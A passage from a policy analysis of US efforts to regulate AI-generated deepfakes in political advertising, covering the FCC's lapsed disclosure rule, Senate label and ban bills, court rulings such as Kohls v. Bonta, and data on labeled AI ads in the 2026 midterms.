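Under the FCC's draft, stations could rely on what the buyer told them. The law may not allow the FCC to demand much more. Carr cited a 2022 appeals court decision, *NAB v. FCC*, as forbidding the FCC to make broadcasters investigate whether a sponsor's disclosure is true. He was more worried about the "credible third party," a term the FCC had not defined. He expected political operatives to flood stations with complaints about their opponents' ads, as did FIRE. The Center's trigger might make disputes over ads worse, because people could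 argue about what an ad means as well as how it was made.

EPIC wanted stations to ask about watermarks, the marks that some AI developers embed in their systems' output, and to record them in the political file. EPIC acknowledged that researchers at the University of Maryland had found several ways to break watermarks. A more basic problem is that an advertiser who lies about using AI will presumably lie about the watermark too. The political file would still give outsiders something to check, and a false written answer could embarrass a campaign if discovered.

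A station would know even less about a political ad that arrived inside a network program. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the station might have no information from the advertiser and no way to insert a notice. The FCC asked whether to exempt such ads but did not propose an answer.

### The same ad online

Carr also objected that an ad could carry a notice on television and run without one on a streaming service. He asked whether viewers would conclude that the online version was real. The National Association of Broadcasters and the Motion Picture Association worried that advertisers would move to platforms without a disclosure rule, according to S&P Global (2024).

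The Center replied that traditional media still accounted for over 70 percent of political ad spending. This was a good reason to begin with radio and television. It also makes advertisers unlikely to leave en masse, since few campaigns would give up television to avoid four seconds of text. The Center's reply does not address Carr's point about viewers who see both versions. The broadcasters agreed with the Center that Congress should act, but they wanted the FCC to close the proceeding and leave the whole subject to lawmakers, who could also regulate the advertisers.

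### What happened to the proposal

The FCC never adopted the rule. Its earlier chair had hoped to finish it before the 2024 election. After the change of administration, Carr, who had called the plan unlawful, took over the agency. There is no known order withdrawing the proposal or closing the docket, so it seems to have lapsed without a formal decision.

The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), from August, does not list the proposal among the Media Bureau's proceedings. The omission suggests that nobody at the FCC is working on the plan, but it does not prove that the agency has dropped it, because the published list covers only rules likely to have a significant effect on many small businesses.

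Under Carr, the FCC has shown more interest in limiting state AI rules. Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* that the agency would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It is unclear whether a standard for models would affect state laws on political ads.

For now, stations must follow state laws, which differ widely. Most of these laws exempt broadcasters that cannot legally refuse a candidate's ad, according to the Nevada Broadcasters Association. The exemptions are sensible, since a station should not be punished for airing an ad it has to air. But the FCC's rule would have required the station to add a notice to such an ad. In states with these exemptions, a station can now air a candidate's unlabeled deepfake on television without penalty.

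In October 2026 the FCC was considering whether to loosen its rules on AI in political robocalls. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked for a waiver to let political organizations use artificial or prerecorded voices in unsolicited calls to cellphones. The group said this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that campaigns would use the calls to deceive voters just before the election. Some state and federal laws against deception and voter intimidation would still have applied to the calls.

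## Label or ban: the federal bills and the evidence

With the FEC and the FCC doing little to regulate deepfake ads, supporters of a federal rule had to look to Congress. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored two Senate bills, neither of which became law. The *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (S. 3875) would have made sponsors label ads that use generative AI. The *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (S. 2770), introduced in 2023, would have banned deceptive AI fakes of federal candidates.

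### What each bill would do

| | Label bill (S. 3875) | Ban (S. 2770) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who pays for a covered political ad | Anyone who knowingly distributes the material to influence an election or raise money |
| Trigger | Images, audio or video that generative AI created or materially altered | Realistic AI fakes that would mislead a reasonable person about someone's appearance, speech or conduct |
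| Exceptions | Minor edits that leave a reasonable person's understanding basically unchanged | Satire, parody, and news coverage that warns the audience |
| Enforcement | FEC penalties of up to $50,000 per ad | Lawsuits by the candidate shown |

The label bill covers all kinds of public advertising, including mail and telephone banks, that urges a vote for or against a candidate or asks for campaign money. From 120 days before a primary until the general election, it also covers ads that merely refer to a candidate, and a cloned voice counts as a reference.

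The bill exempts AI content only if the alterations are minor and people's understanding is unchanged, although *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee*, from the law firm Mintz, says either condition is enough. An ad in which an AI narrator reads true statements would apparently need a label, because AI created the whole voice, even though the ad misleads nobody. This makes the bill's trigger closer to the FCC's than to the Brennan Center's, which depends on whether viewers would be misled.

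A sponsor that followed a format set out in the bill would be sure to comply. A video would carry a written notice throughout and a spoken notice of at least four seconds saying that the sponsor "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication." That wording is misleading for an ad in which AI made one background and everything else is real.

The FEC would set penalties according to a sponsor's record and how widely the ad ran. A sponsor who failed to answer a complaint in time would be treated as admitting the complaint's factual claims. A complainant could go to court after 45 days of FEC inaction, instead of the usual 120. The shorter wait would have been useful after April 2025, when the FEC lost its quorum, but 45 days is still a long time in the fall of an election year.

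The ban instead relies on candidates to enforce it. If Reed's campaign ran its deepfake of Hall promising to close the veterans' hospital, Hall could ask a court to stop the ad and award damages. Unlike § 30124, the ban would also let her do this if a super PAC had paid for the ad. She would have to prove her case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits, and if she lost, the court could make her pay the other side's legal fees. An earlier draft would have made every violation automatically defamatory, but the committee removed that clause.

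Reed could not rely on a label to escape the ban, because the bill does not guarantee that labeling an ad makes it legal. A prominent label might still persuade a court that no reasonable viewer would have been fooled.

Ken Paxton might do better to claim parody. In his ad, a fake James Talarico defaces a Bible and announces that "in the beginning God was non-binary." Paxton could call this satire, although Talarico says such ads lie about him. The super PAC that showed Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments could make that argument even more easily. The ban would be most useful against fakes that are ordinary enough for viewers to believe.

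### From committee to the Senate floor

The Senate Rules Committee approved both bills 9–2 on May 15, 2024. The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2024) called the votes bipartisan, but *With GOP opposed, U.S. Senate panel advances bills to combat AI* reported that no Republican supported either bill. Some absent Republicans voted no by proxy, and the official count excluded their votes. The bills did have Republican cosponsors outside the committee. Josh Hawley and Susan Collins had cosponsored the ban, and Lisa Murkowski had cosponsored the label bill.

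Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, argued that both bills burdened speech, defined AI too vaguely and intruded on the states' control of elections. Her point about vagueness has some force against the label bill, because sponsors would have to guess when an alteration became "material." Her objection about state control is weaker, because the bills deal with federal campaigns.

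On July 31, 2024, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the bills by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. After the ban failed to pass, she tried the label bill, which she said was on "solid Constitutional ground" because the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), Fischer objected that the label bill recycled earlier disclosure bills that had failed because they burdened free speech.

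Klobuchar's main example that day was a parody that Elon Musk had just posted on X, in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice said things she had never said. Klobuchar accepted that the ban would not cover it, but thought viewers who heard only a few sentences needed a label. Her own label bill probably would not have required one, because the committee had amended it to apply when someone spends money to finance an ad, and Musk had simply posted a video.

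Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists the ban as dead on January 3. Senators reintroduced the ban as S. 1213 on March 31, 2025, but The Lobby News' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* shows no progress beyond introduction.

### What the Brennan Center supported

The Center is not known to have formally endorsed either bill, and Vandewalker is not known to have commented on them. By contrast, Protect Democracy, which had filed comments with the FEC on Public Citizen's petition, announced its support for both bills by name and number.

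The Center came closest to an endorsement on March 26, 2024, about three weeks after Klobuchar and Murkowski introduced the label bill. Its president, Michael Waldman, praised the two senators' work on bills to label campaign ads that make substantial use of generative AI and wrote that "such reform can't happen fast enough." He did not give a bill number or discuss the text.

Lawrence Norden asked Congress for labels before the labeling bill existed. In *AI Insight Forum*, his statement to senators on November 8, 2023, Norden (2023) recommended that campaigns, PACs and other paid advertisers label AI-generated material that depicts candidates or events "in substantially misleading ways." He did not mention the proposed ban, which had been before the Senate for two months.

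Norden mentioned the Honest Ads Act, S. 486, which would require a public file of online political ads, and suggested that the file could record AI's role in an ad. He approved of that one provision, but his statement does not show that the Center endorsed the whole bill as an answer to deepfakes.

Klobuchar and Representative Yvette Clarke had introduced another label bill in 2023, the REAL Political Advertisements Act. It never reached a vote in either chamber, according to *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries*. Neither Norden nor Waldman named it.

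The Brennan Center's February 2025 agenda again recommended labels as the general rule, with narrow bans on deceptions about voting and possibly on invented election fraud. Klobuchar's ban is about candidates, so it probably wouldn't cover a fabricated video of officials destroying ballots if no candidate appeared in it. For a fabricated speech by a candidate, the Center would usually recommend a label rather than a ban.

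The Center's preferred law would therefore combine parts of the two bills. It would use a trigger much like the ban's but require a label, as the label bill does. It would also cover cheapfakes, which both bills omit.

### Why courts treat labels and bans differently

The Center's preference for labels rests partly on two Supreme Court decisions about sponsor notices. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Court upheld federal rules that made political advertisers identify themselves. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld the disclosure rules by eight votes to one. It reasoned that disclosure can burden speech but does not prevent anyone from speaking.

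The Court therefore applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a disclosure rule to have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest, and it held that informing voters was important enough. A ban normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule drawn as narrowly as possible, so a ban is hard to justify if a label would protect voters well enough.

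*Citizens United* also answers the complaint that the label bill's notice would take up too much of an ad. The group that brought the case objected to spending four seconds of each ad on a spoken notice, since some of its ads lasted only ten seconds, but the Court upheld the requirement. Klobuchar's bill would add another four seconds to the existing sponsor notice, which could leave a very short ad little time for its message.

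The difference between the two kinds of notice gives critics a better argument. A sponsor notice adds a fact about the speaker that the speaker can hardly dispute, while an AI label comments on the message and may imply that viewers should distrust it. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that forcing people to deliver a government-written notice usually changes the content of their speech, which can bring much stricter review. *McConnell* and *Citizens United* did not involve a notice of this kind, so they do not fully support Klobuchar's confidence.

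The best argument for a label is that it is true and short. "This video contains AI-generated images" is a fact about how the ad was made. In its 2025 agenda, the Center suggests "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated." That label is just as short, but like the wording the Center offered the FCC, it would be fair only on misleading material.

### *Kohls v. Bonta*

California tested these arguments in 2024 with AB 2839, a law that banned distributing materially deceptive election content about candidates and some other subjects around election time. Christopher Kohls, who had made the Harris parody that Musk posted, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. On October 2, 2024, federal judge John Mendez issued a preliminary injunction against most of the law. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* explains that he found the law likely to be overbroad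 and to restrict protected political expression, including satire.

The law let people publish parody if they labeled it, but the label on a video had to be at least as large as the largest other text in it. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen. Mendez thought this requirement was probably unconstitutional too, because the label drowned out the video's message. He left in place a requirement for spoken notices in audio-only material, which he considered less burdensome.

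Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. After a challenge by X, he also ruled against AB 2655, a separate California law that would have made large platforms block some political deepfakes. That decision relied on the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, so it has little bearing on labels. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reports that a Hawaii deepfake law was also struck down on First Amendment grounds.

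The Center called the California law "unduly broad" and thought a well-drafted exemption for satire might have been appropriate. It still expected courts to give legislatures much more room to require labels than to impose bans. The injunction only partly supports that view, since Mendez blocked both a ban and a label requirement, the latter because the label was too big.

Klobuchar's label bill would be easier to defend than California's requirement. Its suggested format calls for letters as large as most of the text in the ad, while California required them to match the largest text, and sponsors could comply in other ways. Its main weakness is that it does not exempt parody. Her proposed ban does, so Kohls would have had a good defense under it, but the ban would still stop other political speech and would face strict scrutiny.

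Another California law, AB 2355, requires only a label. Political committees must state when an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Kohls's case did not concern this law. Labels are more common than bans across the states. Solender counted 27 states that require some form of disclosure and four that prohibit certain deepfakes. Minnesota's ban covers even labeled deepfakes. Minnesota and Texas limit their bans to a period before an election, while Maryland's applies all year.

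### Do viewers notice a label?

In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested two of the label wordings that states use. They showed people ads by fictional candidates, some with a label and some without. One label followed Florida's law and disclosed the use of generative AI. The other followed Michigan's and warned that the ad had been manipulated and showed speech or conduct that did not occur.

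Viewers who were shown a label trusted the candidate behind the ad less, though many participants did not notice the label. The effect on those who did notice it was therefore probably larger than the average effect.

This supports arguments on both sides. Someone who fakes an opponent's words arguably deserves to lose some trust, and that risk might discourage other campaigns from doing the same. But a candidate who used AI for something harmless could lose just as much trust, which supports the critics' claim that a label is a burden and the Center's claim that only misleading ads should carry one. The risk of losing trust also gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI or to make the notice as faint as the law allows.

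The candidates were invented, so the participants had no loyalty to them. Voters who already love or hate a real candidate may react less. The experiment also measured opinions shortly after people saw an ad, which are weak evidence of how they would vote.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 164 AI ads in the midterms by September 4, with just under $80 million spent on them. Franz and Ridout, two of the project's directors, rounded these figures to "almost 170" ads and $80 million. In May the project had found only 33 ads and about $20 million in spending.

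The project's October count was 220 AI-generated ads and $137 million in spending, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that Republican advertisers paid for 81 percent of the ads and Democrats for 12 percent.

In September, 31 percent of the ads carried a label disclosing their use of AI, but those ads accounted for only 22 percent of the spending. By October, the share with a label had fallen to 27 percent. If the researchers built the October list by adding new ads to the September one, about one in seven of the new ads had a label.

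The real share is probably even lower. The project found its ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, and otherwise through news reports and its own staff's observations. These methods make labeled ads easier to find and may miss well-made fakes that have no label.

These figures do not measure how many sponsors broke the law. The unlabeled Ossoff ads, for example, broke no Georgia labeling rule. Many state laws cover only deceptive content, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Calculating a compliance rate would require a count of the ads that legally needed a label, which the project did not publish.

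There is other evidence that the state laws are not working well. Goldin (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that the laws had not stopped campaigns from leaving out disclosures. Enforcement is also new. According to the state's public broadcaster, OPB (2026), Oregon has required labels since 2024, but its law was not tested until 2026.

A federal penalty might not have changed this much. The 220 ads cost more than $600,000 each on average, so the label bill's maximum fine of $50,000 would have added about eight percent. A super PAC that expected a label to spoil its message could leave the label off and pay the fine as part of the ad's cost.

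Some sponsors added a notice but made it easy to miss. In the Senate Republicans' ad, a fake Talarico reads his old posts and praises them. The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small, faint text in a bottom corner, according to The Slop News. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called the fake "hyper-realistic." A researcher would count this ad as labeled, although many viewers must have missed the label. Klobuchar's format, with a spoken notice and larger text, would have been a real improvement.

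Even a prominent label can leave the deception mostly intact. In Michigan, a super PAC called Front Line Action ran an ad against the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed with written and spoken notices that AI had created it "in whole or in part." The ad showed him in a fabricated family photo and playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11." Viewers learned from the notices that AI had made at least part of the ad, but not that the photo was false, and the group told reporters that the ad was grounded in his own statements and documented reporting. A label that identified the invented scenes, as EPIC had proposed to the FCC, would have been more informative.

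Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, made the AI notice part of her attack on Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor. In her ad, an AI-generated Shapiro says the ad "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers." This spoken notice was harder to miss than most of the small-print ones.

Voters seem to want more than a small-print disclaimer. In a poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. The question was about what campaigns should do, so the result does not show whether voters would prefer a ban or a label. But 84 percent also objected to an AI voice that imitates the campaign's own candidate, a use that neither the Center nor Klobuchar wanted to prohibit if it misled nobody.

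None of this shows whether AI ads changed votes. In September, NPR's Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was unclear whether the ads would bring out voters. Campaigns spend most where races are close, so comparing results in places with many AI ads and places with few would not settle the question. Researchers would have to show similar voters the same ad with and without a label, then find out how they voted.
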